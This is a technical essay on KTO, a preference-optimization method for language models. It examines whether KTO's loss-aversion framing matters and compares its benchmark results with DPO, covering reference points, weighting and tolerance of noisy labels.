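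Explanations of KTO often miss that its default weights give a thumbs-down no extra force. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, says the method's insight is that a thumbs-down should produce a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up, because people feel losses more strongly. But the same passage gives both default weights as 1.

When the weights are equal, a small asymmetry remains, but it favors good examples, because the reference point can be above zero but never below it. With z₀ at 2, a good output that has risen to 20 nats is 18 away from the reference point, while a bad output that has fallen to −20 is 22 away. The bad output is on a flatter part of the curve, so its factor is about 0.0090, compared with 0.0122 for the good one. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the curve flattens faster on the loss side.

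### Do the weights match λ at convergence?

Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that an output's label can differ from its position relative to the reference point. They expect that, by the time training converges, all desirable outputs will have positive rewards and all undesirable outputs negative ones. The label would then indicate the side of the reference point, and the two weights would correspond directly to λ. Before then, a desirable output can have a negative reward and still get the same λ_D. They suggest that a future version could use a larger λ_D in that case, which would make the loss side steeper for desirable outputs.

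The assumption about convergence is doubtful for real feedback. If two users give the same answer opposite ratings, it cannot end up both above and below the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues think that most public preference datasets contain contradictory judgments. They also consider it an advantage that KTO largely ignores mislabeled examples, but this means some outputs marked desirable may stay far below the reference point.

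Even if every output did end up on the expected side, the match would come too late to have much effect. The gradient factor is largest at the reference point, where it is 0.025 with β = 0.1 and equal weights, and it falls to about 0.0007 at 50 nats above or below. Once training has separated the good outputs from the bad ones by that much, neither weight greatly affects what the model learns from them. The weights matter most early in training, when good and bad outputs are still mixed on both sides of the reference point.

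KTO also reverses the loss side of prospect theory's curve. In prospect theory, value keeps falling as a loss grows, but in KTO the value of a bad output rises toward λ_U as its implied reward becomes more negative. This makes sense for training, because a more negative reward means the model is less likely to give the bad answer, which is better for users. At convergence, the weights can still reproduce the relative steepness of the two sides of Tversky and Kahneman's curve.

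### What counts as a human-aware loss

The KTO paper also defines a family of human-aware losses, or HALOs, and argues that older methods work well partly because they belong to it. The name is an analogy with "hardware-aware" methods, which engineers design around the limits of a machine. The paper explicitly does not claim that a simple formula fully captures human behavior.

In the 2024 conference version, a training loss is a HALO if it is a linear function of

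$$
v\big(r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_Q[r_\theta(x',y')]\big)
$$

for some value function v and some distribution Q. The distribution describes the examples that serve as a baseline, and their average implied reward is the reference point. A normalizing factor may also multiply the implied reward. A linear function can have a negative slope, which is how KTO's reversed treatment of bad outputs fits the definition.

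The conditions for membership have changed since the first draft.

| Version | What counts as the reward | Condition on the value function | Is SLiC a HALO? | Is loss aversion required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Any reward calculated from the model in training | Never decreasing, and concave in gains | Its main term is | No |
| 2024 conference version | The implied reward | Never decreasing, and concave in gains | No | No |

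SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) is an earlier method that trains on pairs. Its main term raises the log probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one until the gap reaches a set margin. The first draft included a proof that this term was a HALO. But the term doesn't compare the model in training to a reference model, so it does not fit the narrower definition that followed. The 2024 version uses SLiC as one of two non-HALOs in an experiment that tests whether HALOs do better. Since a method can gain or lose HALO status without changing, it is hard to treat that status as a discovery about why methods work.

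"Concave in gains" means that the curve does not get steeper as gains grow, which is roughly diminishing sensitivity. Ethayarajh and colleagues did not require the opposite bend for losses, because a minority of people are risk-averse about losses as well as gains. Neither definition sets how steep the curve must be for losses relative to gains, so λ can be 2.25, 1 or 0.5. Even a straight line, with no diminishing sensitivity and no loss aversion, meets the conditions on the value function.

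### DPO and PPO-Clip as members

The paper's main theorem about this family is that DPO and PPO-Clip are HALOs. For DPO, the proof uses the logarithm of the logistic function as the value function and only the rejected output as the baseline. A preferred output is a gain if its implied reward is higher than the rejected output's, and a loss if it is lower. This requires no new assumption about people, because it only restates DPO's training loss.

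PPO-Clip is a version of Proximal Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use in RLHF. It works with individual tokens. Each token has an advantage A, which measures how much better or worse it is than expected, and the algorithm limits how much an update can benefit from changing a token's probability. For tokens with a positive advantage, the first draft's proof uses the value function

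$$
v(z) = A \min(e^z,\, 1 + \epsilon)
$$

where ε sets the limit. This curve does not meet the draft's own requirement of concavity in gains. It gets steeper as z rises from zero, then goes flat at log(1 + ε), which is about 0.18 when ε is 0.2. Over the range where the curve still rises, each further gain adds more value than the one before, the reverse of diminishing sensitivity. The 2024 definition keeps the concavity requirement.

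The current proof chooses Q so that PPO-Clip's reference point is exactly zero. Such a Q nearly always exists, because the probabilities under each model sum to 1. If training has made some outputs more probable, it has made others less probable, and a suitable mixture of the two has an average implied reward of zero. By the same reasoning, KTO would still be a HALO if its reference point were fixed at zero, although the 2024 version calls the reference point necessary for KTO to qualify. The definition therefore barely restricts even the reference point, the part of prospect theory that KTO seems to preserve best.

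Liu and colleagues say that DPO, KTO, PPO and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method that compares several outputs for the same prompt) all encode a prospect-theoretic model of utility. But they also list a λ above 1 among the salient qualities of a value function, and KTO with equal weights lacks that quality.

DPO comes closer to loss aversion than KTO with equal weights does, because its value function is steeper for losses than for gains. Its slope at a distance z below the reference point is e^z times its slope at the same distance above. This ratio is about 1.35 when z is 0.3, reaches 2.25 when z is about 0.81, and keeps growing, so no single λ describes it. Rafailov and colleagues had described the same property as larger updates for pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round, and they derived it from the Bradley-Terry model alone.

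## How much of KTO's performance comes from loss aversion?

KTO is loss-neutral by default, meaning it gives good and bad examples equal weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues set both weights, λ_D and λ_U, to 1 unless they say otherwise, so loss aversion cannot explain most of their results. It could still be worth adding if KTO worked better with a larger weight on bad examples.

### KTO and DPO in 2024

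The main comparison covered seven models from two families, Pythia (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and Llama (7 to 30 billion). Ethayarajh and colleagues trained them on three public datasets of human preferences. DPO used pairs of outputs, and KTO used the same outputs with each pair split into one good and one bad example. GPT-4 then judged whether each model's answer was better than an answer from the dataset.

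KTO and DPO did about equally well at every size when supervised fine-tuning came first. Without it, KTO did better on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. There was no significant difference on the Pythia models. KTO's advantage without supervised fine-tuning comes partly from a weakness of DPO, since models trained with DPO alone tended to ramble and invent whole conversations.

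Human judges favored KTO over DPO more clearly than GPT-4 did. Paid workers read a conversation and chose between a reply from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and the one in the dataset. They chose the model's reply 72.9% of the time after KTO training and 62.1% after DPO training. With 214 comparisons for each method, the difference was significant at the 5% level. When GPT-4 was the judge, the rates were 65.2% and 60.0%, which was not a significant difference. The workers never compared the two models' replies directly, and they skipped questions that needed specialist knowledge, such as coding.

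KTO also did well without paired data. When Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one output per prompt, which removed 72% of the training data, the KTO model still won 63.1% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4. The largest gain came on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where replacing DPO with KTO raised the score of another 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr, from 40.0% to 53.5%.

### Later and independent comparisons

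Other researchers' results are less favorable. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, compared the methods on Anthropic-HH, one of the three collections in the original study, and found that KTO improved on supervised fine-tuning by only about half as much as DPO did. They also simulated user feedback in which the good and bad examples came from different mixes of tasks, as they would if a model wrote well but coded badly. With this feedback, KTO failed to improve the smaller of their two models on two of the three datasets. This weakness is more serious because KTO's main practical attraction is that it can learn from this kind of feedback.

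*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) reports scores on MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers out of 10. KTO's average score was slightly lower than DPO's across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nearly all of the gap came from one model, a Mistral model that scored 7.9 with KTO and 8.9 with DPO.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) made a more tightly controlled comparison, using the same code, data and model family for every method. The models were trained on their own answers to GSM8K problems. KTO and DPO were statistically indistinguishable at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs per method, but DPO was ahead at 7 billion. None of the 19 alternatives to DPO tested, including KTO, was significantly better than DPO.

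Developers still use KTO for newer kinds of model. In *Bathys*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. They marked whole searches as desirable or undesirable and ran KTO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On 200 questions, KTO beat DPO at both model sizes, and DPO made both models worse than they were after supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues weighted desirable and undesirable searches equally. They caution that their scores do not establish statistical significance and that the two methods received the data in different forms.

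| Study | Model | Test | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2024 | Mistral, 7B | Human judges | 72.9% | 62.1% |
| Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2024 | Zephyr, 7B | GSM8K | 53.5% | 40.0% |
| *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, 2025 | Four models, 7B to 9B | MT-Bench | 8.78 | 9.05 |
| Li, 2026 | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | GSM8K | 50.5% | 49.8% |
| Li, 2026 | Qwen 2.5, 7B | GSM8K | 80.2% | 83.9% |
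| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Search agent, 9B | BrowseComp, 200 questions | 57.0% | 49.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Search agent, 27B | BrowseComp, 200 questions | 66.5% | 63.5% |

Some of these comparisons may understate what KTO can do. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that performance depends more on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, than on any other setting. KTO usually needs a rate 2 to 10 times as high as DPO's, but Li used the same rate for both, as did Jung and colleagues. However, Ethayarajh and colleagues also used DPO's usual rate in most of their own experiments, and KTO still did well. So KTO is competitive with DPO but does not reliably beat it.

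### The recommended weights favor good examples

Developers often have more examples of one kind than of the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

$$
1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}
$$

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. The good examples together should count for at least as much as the bad ones, and for up to 1.5 times as much. With equal numbers of each, the weight on a bad example should be between 0.67 and 1 times the weight on a good one. A loss aversion coefficient of 2 would put the fraction at 0.5, well outside the range.

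The range came from experiments rather than psychology. A balance of 4 to 3 in favor of good examples worked best on data sampled from the three preference collections, while an equal balance worked best on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by a language model. Ethayarajh and colleagues infer that sensitivity to gains helps more than sensitivity to losses, and suggest this is because most benchmarks depend more on producing good outputs than on avoiding bad ones.

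One experiment in the KTO paper shows how little the weights have to do with human attitudes. The researchers discarded 90% of the good examples, which left ten bad examples for every good one. They then set the weight on good examples (λ_D) to 13.33 and the weight on bad ones (λ_U) to 1. The resulting Llama model still did better than one trained with DPO. If the ratio of the weights measured loss aversion, the loss-aversion coefficient would be 0.075, which would describe someone who barely notices losses. The large weight made up for the missing good examples, as weights often do in machine learning when one class is rare.

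### What happens when bad examples count double

Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested unequal weights on a balanced dataset, where the weights did not have to correct for a shortage of desirable or undesirable examples. They trained Zephyr on UltraFeedback, kept λ_U at 1 and varied λ_D. The table shows the ratio λ_U/λ_D, which acts as the loss aversion coefficient. All scores are percentages.

| Weight on bad examples relative to good | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (math) | HumanEval (coding) | BBH (hard reasoning tasks) |
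|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.4 | 47.0 | 32.2 | 30.5 |
| 1.33 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 30.3 | 50.6 |
| 1 (default) | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| 0.75 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 45.4 |
| 0.5 | 58.1 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 45.3 |

Counting bad examples twice as much as good ones is close to the average loss aversion that Brown and colleagues found in people. Compared with equal weights, this ratio lowered the BBH score by 22.1 points and the GSM8K score by 6.5. The coding score rose by 1.3 points, but it rose by about as much when good examples counted double, so the rise is not evidence for loss aversion in particular.

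Counting good examples double also lowered scores, by 10.5 points on GSM8K (more than the opposite change did) and by 7.3 points on BBH. The loss-neutral setting scored highest on both tests.

Small differences in this table mean little. Ethayarajh and colleagues report no repeat runs, and in Li's experiments five KTO runs that differed only in random seed had a standard deviation of 2.1 points on GSM8K. Every GSM8K score in the table is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests a test of 200 questions. With that few questions, the standard error of the difference between two scores near 50% is about 5 points, so even the 6.5-point drop could be due to chance. The BBH drop is much too large to attribute to chance.

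BBH may exaggerate the damage, however. It gives credit only for exact matches, so a model that reasons correctly but formats its answer wrongly gets none. Li found an extreme case in which a model scored 62.9% on GSM8K with lenient marking and 10.7% with strict marking. *SLIME* describes how heavy penalties could cause this kind of failure. Rejected answers are often fluent and partly correct, so pushing their probability down too hard can suppress good grammar and formatting along with the errors. Zephyr's nearly unchanged MMLU score fits this explanation, since it suggests the model had not lost much knowledge.

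The sweep also covers only one base model and one dataset, and all four tests have right and wrong answers. KTO's claim to loss aversion is about what people value, so the closest test would be to have people judge models trained with different weights, which the human evaluation did not do. The sweep is therefore good evidence that a human-sized coefficient did not improve Zephyr on these benchmarks, but weaker evidence about whether people would prefer the resulting model's answers.

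### A curve with a steeper loss side

Another experiment came closer to testing prospect theory's version of loss aversion, which depends on an outcome's position relative to a reference point rather than its label. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried a "concave" variant of KTO that replaces the logistic function σ(z) with its logarithm, which DPO also uses. The table gives the slopes of the two curves for a good output, with β = 0.1.

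| Distance from the reference point | Slope of σ (standard KTO) | Slope of log σ (concave variant) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 nats below | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 10 nats below | 0.197 | 0.731 |
| At the reference point | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 10 nats above | 0.197 | 0.269 |
| 50 nats above | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The concave curve is 2.7 times as steep 10 nats below the reference point as 10 nats above it, while the standard curve is equally steep at both. For a bad output the curve is mirrored, so it is steeper where the model still gives the output too much probability. The variant is therefore loss-averse in both cases, because it gives more weight to falling short of the reference point than to exceeding it.

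The concave variant scored lower than standard KTO on GSM8K (42.5 versus 53.5) and BBH (43.2 versus 52.6). Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers, was also lower (7.4% versus 12.5%). It scored higher on TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages (36.6 versus 31.2). On all of these tests it was within 3 points of DPO, so most of KTO's advantage over DPO in this experiment disappeared when the two methods used the same curve.

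The concave variant changes loss aversion, but it also removes diminishing sensitivity to losses. Its slope keeps rising toward 1 as losses grow, while the standard curve's slope falls back to zero. At 50 nats below the reference point, the variant is about 150 times as steep. An output labeled good that stays that far below may be mislabeled, and the variant would keep pushing the model toward it at nearly full strength. The variant's lower scores could come from the loss of diminishing sensitivity rather than from the moderate asymmetry near the reference point.

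Jung and colleagues' results also suggest that the steeper loss side is not harmful in itself, and that how well the curve works depends on where its reference point lies. Their method, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), uses the same logarithmic curve but puts the reference point halfway between the average rewards of good and bad outputs. With that change alone, the curve did better than DPO on Anthropic-HH for the smaller model, while KTO lagged behind. With the reference point fixed at zero, the curve did worse than DPO.

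### Removing other parts of KTO

Standard KTO has no loss aversion, so no experiment could remove it. The other ablations tested different parts of the method, again on Zephyr and UltraFeedback. The average in the table covers the four benchmarks from the weight sweep, plus TydiQA and AlpacaEval 2.

| Version | GSM8K | BBH | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 39.9 |
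| One output per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 39.7 |
| No reference model, λ_D = 1.75 | 47.5 | 51.6 | 38.8 |
| Reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 38.1 |
| Concave curve | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.4 |
| Straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 29.7 |
| DPO, for comparison | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.1 |

Setting the reference point to zero instead of estimating it lowered KTO's scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH, so the estimate appears to help a little. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest skipping the estimate if a developer has already fine-tuned the model on the same good examples, because they expect it to be close to zero in that case.

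Replacing the curve with a straight line hurt performance by far the most. The straight line has no diminishing sensitivity, so every example has the same influence however much training has already changed the model's probability of producing it. But it still weights gains and losses equally, as standard KTO does. The large drop in its BBH score therefore shows that the curve needs to flatten, but isn't evidence for loss aversion.

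The version without a reference model used a λ_D of 1.75, which again favors good examples. Changing λ_D to 1.5 or 2 lowered its scores on GSM8K and BBH by several points. Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained a model with KTO on good examples only. With a low β, the results were similar to those of supervised fine-tuning, so in that setting KTO offered little without bad examples to learn from.

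### Do human-aware losses work better?

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether human-aware losses (HALOs) work better than other losses by comparing two HALOs with two non-HALOs on the same seven Pythia and Llama models. The HALOs were DPO and a simplified version of PPO that trained on a fixed dataset, with a reward of +1 for every preferred output and −1 for every rejected one. The non-HALOs were SLiC and conditional supervised fine-tuning, which adds a "good" or "bad" marker to each training example and then supplies the "good" marker when people use the model.

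The HALOs did at least as well as the non-HALOs at every size, but the difference was significant only for models with 13 billion parameters or more. Only the HALO-trained Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters won at least half of their comparisons with answers from the dataset. Up to 7 billion parameters, none of the methods improved much on supervised fine-tuning, so most of the models were too small to show a difference between HALOs and non-HALOs.

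The experiment has only two methods in each group, and they differ in many other ways, so it cannot show that belonging to the family caused the difference. For example, SLiC's main term does not use a reference model, and this alone could explain a gap, since KTO also got worse without one. Ethayarajh and colleagues also had to adapt some of the methods, replacing part of SLiC with a substitute that needs less compute and making several changes to stabilize PPO. They accept that nobody can say HALOs are categorically better.

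The comparison provides even less evidence about loss aversion, which the definition of a HALO does not require. DPO's value function is steeper for losses, while PPO's is weighted toward gains for tokens with a positive advantage. Yet the two performed about equally well on every model except the largest. If loss aversion were an important cause of DPO's success, a method with the opposite asymmetry should have done worse on the smaller models too.

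### Could loss aversion help with safety?

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the bad examples together should count for more than the good ones in tasks where avoiding the worst outputs matters most, such as preventing toxic language. This is plausible, since one abusive reply may do more harm than one excellent reply does good. A developer could make that judgment without believing that people are loss-averse about money. Ethayarajh and colleagues do not test the suggestion, and the closest later evidence comes from other methods or from altered versions of KTO.

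*BSO* (2026) describes a method that trains on pairs, with a setting that gives extra weight to pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, a low setting of 0.2 gave the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. Putting more weight on safety, at 0.6 and especially at 1.0, sharply reduced both. The setting is not a loss aversion coefficient, so we can't infer the right ratio for KTO from its values, but the result suggests that extra weight helps only within limits.

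*GuardPaint* (2026) used much more uneven weights in a safety system for image generators. Its version of KTO gave safe images a weight of 1, images with nudity 5 and violent images 12. The developers ran into several failures and switched to BCO, so a method can have strongly loss-averse weights and still not work well enough to keep. The weights may not have caused the failures, because this version also measured rewards differently and calculated its reference point from safe images alone.

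*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes a more general argument for loss-averse weights. It argues that a thumbs-down carries more information than a thumbs-up, because a bad rating firmly rules out a region of possible answers, while a good rating only hints at one acceptable answer among many. But KTO's default settings do not weight bad ratings more heavily than good ones. The premise is also questionable, since a bad rating rules out one particular answer and leaves countless other bad ones, whereas a good rating gives the model something to imitate.

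Experimental evidence suggests that bad examples can be especially informative. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained models on multiple-choice questions. During one phase of training, each wrong answer they added improved accuracy much more than each right answer did. Plausible wrong answers had the most influence. Training on right answers alone did little to make these plausible wrong answers less probable, so the models learned something from wrong answers that they did not learn from right ones. This is a reason to include bad examples and choose them carefully, but it does not show that each one should count double.

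### Successes and failures in reinforcement learning

The best evidence for weighting failures more heavily comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem, a program marks the answer right or wrong, and training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained some models only on successes and others only on failures, using 7,500 math problems.

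Training only on failures was surprisingly effective. It improved the models at nearly every number of attempts per problem and often matched PPO and GRPO, which train on both successes and failures. Training only on successes made one of the two models more likely to solve a problem on the first try. But with more than eight attempts per problem, that model solved fewer problems than it had before training, because too much of its probability was now concentrated on solutions it already tended to produce. Penalizing failures preserves variety by moving probability to other answers the model might plausibly give. Zhu and colleagues then trained on both successes and failures, with extra weight on failures, and got better overall results than with PPO or GRPO.

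In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) multiplied the weight on either successes or failures by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 when training a math model with 7 billion parameters. Validation results were best when failures counted twice as much as successes. Too much weight on failures made the model overcautious and slowed its learning, while too much on successes made it repeat familiar solutions.

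Tang and colleagues found less benefit than Zhu and colleagues in training on failures alone. Training a distilled reasoning model on only failures or only successes damaged its performance. Another model eventually produced garbled text when trained only on failures, and learned to guess answers without reasoning when trained only on successes. Both studies support giving failures extra weight in some settings, but Tang and colleagues' results show that successes still matter.

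These findings suggest the opposite of KTO's recommended weights, perhaps because the examples come from different sources. In reinforcement learning, the failures are the model's own recent mistakes, so penalizing them corrects something it is likely to do again. KTO learns from a fixed dataset, and many of its bad examples may be texts that the model would rarely produce. Making those texts even less likely brings less benefit and may still damage fluency. The two kinds of study also measure performance differently, and a model that gets many attempts at a problem gains more from variety than one that must answer once.

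Tang and colleagues' best ratio happens to match the usual estimate of human loss aversion. But a program graded the answers in their experiments, and nobody experienced a gain or a loss. The extra weight on failures helped because it kept the model exploring, and it would have done so no matter how loss-averse people are.

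## Can KTO's success be explained without psychology?

KTO has no loss aversion by default, but it keeps two other ideas from prospect theory, the reference point and diminishing sensitivity. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that such features work partly because they reflect human biases. Each can also be explained in machine learning terms. The reference point resembles a classifier's threshold, and diminishing sensitivity, which flattens the curve, resembles a training loss suited to unreliable labels. The weights λ_D and λ_U resemble the usual correction for having more examples of one kind than another.

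### Good and bad outputs as a classification problem

A classifier, such as a spam filter, gives each item a score, and the logistic function σ turns the score into a probability. Developers usually train classifiers with cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.105, and if it gives 10%, the loss is 2.30.

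Jung and colleagues treat the language model itself as the classifier. An output's score, u, is its implied reward multiplied by β. For a preferred output with score u_w and a rejected one with score u_l, the two training losses are

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(u_w - u_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\log\sigma(u_w) - \log\sigma(-u_l)
$$

Cross-entropy judges each output separately, while DPO compares them. Jung and colleagues prove that the cross-entropy is always the larger of the two. Since −log σ(x) equals log(1 + e^(−x)), the proof only requires multiplying two brackets, with x = u_w and y = −u_l:

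$$
(1+e^{-x})(1+e^{-y}) = 1 + e^{-(x+y)} + e^{-x} + e^{-y}
$$

The logarithm of the left side is the cross-entropy, and the logarithm of the sum of the first two terms on the right is the DPO loss. The other two terms are positive, so the cross-entropy must be larger than the DPO loss. A model with a low cross-entropy on separate ratings therefore also has a low DPO loss, even though it was never trained on comparisons between outputs.

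| u_w | u_l | DPO loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.018 | 0.254 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.127 | 3.055 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.127 | 0.627 |

The bound is loose in the third row. The model ranks the pair correctly, but the cross-entropy is high because the bad output still has a positive score. Subtracting 4 from both scores gives the last row. The DPO loss stays the same because the difference between the scores hasn't changed, while the cross-entropy falls by about 80%.

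Jung and colleagues call this subtraction a reward shift. With a shift of δ, the two extra terms become e^(−(u_w − δ)) and e^(u_l − δ). Their product doesn't depend on δ, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The best shift is therefore the midpoint:

$$
\delta = \frac{u_w + u_l}{2}
$$

This is why BCO, Jung and colleagues' method, uses the midpoint between the good and bad averages.

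The shift δ plays the same role in the formula as KTO's reference point, since both are subtracted from the reward before σ is applied. But δ is the threshold that makes the bound tightest, so it requires no theory of what people expect. It can also move with the rewards. If the average implied rewards of good and bad outputs fall to −6 and −14 nats during training, δ can sit at their midpoint, −10. KTO's reference point can't go below zero, so both averages would fall below it.

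The theorem is about cross-entropy, and KTO uses σ without the logarithm. KTO's loss can't be an upper bound on DPO's, because it never exceeds 2 for a pair when both weights are 1, and DPO's has no limit. A similar result does hold, however. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that the model assigns to the wrong ranking is 1 − σ(u_w − u_l). With both weights at 1 and a shared reference point,

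$$
1-\sigma(u_w-u_l) \;<\; \big[1-\sigma(u_w-\beta z_0)\big] + \sigma(u_l-\beta z_0)
$$

This follows from Jung and colleagues' inequality, which implies that σ(x + y) is greater than σ(x)σ(y). The right side is KTO's training loss for the two outputs, and whenever it is below 0.5, the model must rank the pair correctly. So KTO can learn preferences from single ratings for much the same reason that an ordinary classifier can.

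### Training on unreliable labels

Research on mislabeled data offers a reason why KTO's curve should do better than cross-entropy, which classification alone doesn't explain. For a single example at a distance z from the reference point, with a weight of 1, KTO's training loss is 1 − σ(z) if the label is good and σ(z) if it is bad, so the two losses always add up to 1. Researchers call a loss symmetric when its values for the two labels have a constant sum, and by 2015 they had shown that this one, the sigmoid loss, tolerates random errors in labels.

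Suppose a fraction η of the labels are wrong at random, and write ℓ for the loss with the correct label. The average loss is then

$$
(1-\eta)\,\ell + \eta\,(1-\ell) = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,\ell
$$

If 20% of the labels are wrong, the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.6ℓ. It has the same minimum as ℓ, but its gradient is 60% as strong, so training is slower. This holds only if fewer than half the labels are wrong and the errors are random. If raters consistently reward flattery, a symmetric loss will teach the model to flatter.

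Cross-entropy isn't symmetric. For a score z, its losses under the two labels add up to more than |z|, so a confident score incurs a large loss when the label is wrong. With 20% of labels wrong, the score that minimizes expected loss for a good output is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, however good the output is.

KTO and cross-entropy also differ in their gradients. KTO's gradient includes the factor βσ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which approaches zero when z is very large or very negative. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that the whole gradient then approaches zero too, provided that the gradient of the log probability stays bounded. Cross-entropy gives the largest gradients to the examples that the model gets most wrong, some of which are likely to be mislabeled.

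KTO can't distinguish a wrong label from a hard example, though. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it may ignore difficult data that the model needs to learn from, and they suggest a lower β and more passes through the data. With β = 0.1, a good output 50 nats below the reference point gets only about 3% of the maximum push. With β = 0.01, it gets 94% of the maximum, but that maximum is ten times smaller, so more passes may be necessary.

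### When raters contradict each other

Ethayarajh and colleagues' theorem on contradictory feedback turns out to be a case of the same calculation. Suppose a fraction p of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the rest prefer B. When KTO splits these pairs into single examples, A is good with frequency p and bad with frequency 1 − p. The minority's judgments therefore act like wrong labels. With equal weights λ, the total training loss is

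$$
\lambda + \lambda(2p-1)\big[\sigma(z_B) - \sigma(z_A)\big]
$$

The contradictions only multiply the gradient by 2p − 1, where p is the majority's share. A 90% majority produces 80% of the gradient that a unanimous group would, and a 60% majority produces 20%. In both cases the update makes A more probable relative to B.

DPO can end up favoring B. At its optimum, the ratio of the two probabilities is

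$$
\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}
$$

With β = 0.1 and a 60% majority, the first factor is about 58, so B stays more probable than A only if the reference model made it more than about 58 times as probable. With a 51% majority, 1.5 times is enough. This is consistent with DPO's design, because its objective deliberately limits how far the model moves from the reference model, and its implied reward still ranks A higher.

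The theorem's claim about KTO has become weaker. In the 2024 conference version, the best possible KTO model would always produce the majority's answer. The current version says only that an update raises the relative probability of that answer. A series of such updates could end before that answer becomes the more likely one, so the theorem no longer shows that KTO ends up with the majority's answer where DPO does not.

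The theorem also requires equal weights. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, λ_D is 1, and λ_U is 2.25, the 1992 median estimate of human loss aversion. A's good ratings push its probability up with a strength of 0.6, and its bad ratings push it down with a strength of 0.4 × 2.25, or 0.9. B gets an even larger net push downward. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so they can't both fall. If A's probability is below 24% at the beginning of training, the update makes the majority's answer even less likely. Human-level loss aversion can therefore remove the protection that the theorem describes.

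Treating the minority as noise also has a moral drawback. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that always siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

### Why the curve has to level off

Symmetry isn't enough to make a training loss work. Replacing σ(z) with z gives losses of −z and z, which also have a constant sum. Yet this linear variant's score on the BBH reasoning tasks collapsed.

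| Curve | Symmetric? | Bounded? | Result with Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (standard KTO) | Yes | Yes | Best of the three on math and reasoning |
| Logarithm of the logistic | No | Only from below | Worse on both |
| Straight line | Yes | No | Reasoning score collapsed |

If KTO's value function is a straight line, the training loss can fall without limit. A good answer with a log probability of −60 can gain at most 60 nats, because no probability exceeds 1. A bad answer can go from −60 to −600 and then −6,000, and every nat reduces the loss by the same amount. Users would notice no benefit, since the model was already extremely unlikely to produce that answer. But the model uses the same parameters for all its text, so these updates can also damage good answers.

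Ethayarajh and colleagues call the straight line "risk-neutral", which suggests that it fails because people aren't risk-neutral. Their simplified version of PPO is evidence against that explanation. Its curve for preferred outputs has increasing, not diminishing, sensitivity until the probability ratio reaches 4, yet it kept up with DPO on all but the largest model. Like KTO, it limits how much an example can matter. This evidence is limited because the researchers also added a penalty for drifting from the reference model, which could have prevented a collapse by itself.

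### Weights for unequal classes

A fraud detector trained on a thousand honest payments for every fraudulent one can score well by labeling every payment honest. Developers often correct this by giving the rare examples more weight. KTO's weights can also correct for such an imbalance, and Ethayarajh and colleagues mention that more complex weights could be used for importance sampling, a standard way to correct for unrepresentative data.

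The calculation for contradictory ratings shows how the correction works. If a fraction p of an output's ratings are good, KTO pushes its probability up when

$$
p\,\lambda_D > (1-p)\,\lambda_U, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_D + \lambda_U}
$$

With equal weights, KTO makes an output more likely only if more than 50% of its ratings are good. If a dataset has ten bad ratings for every good one, the average approval rate is 1 in 11, or 9.1%, so equal weights would push down nearly everything, including outputs that are much better than average. Setting λ_D, the weight on good ratings, to 10 lowers the threshold to that average, so KTO raises the outputs people like more than average. Ethayarajh and colleagues used a weight of 13.33, which puts the threshold at 7%.

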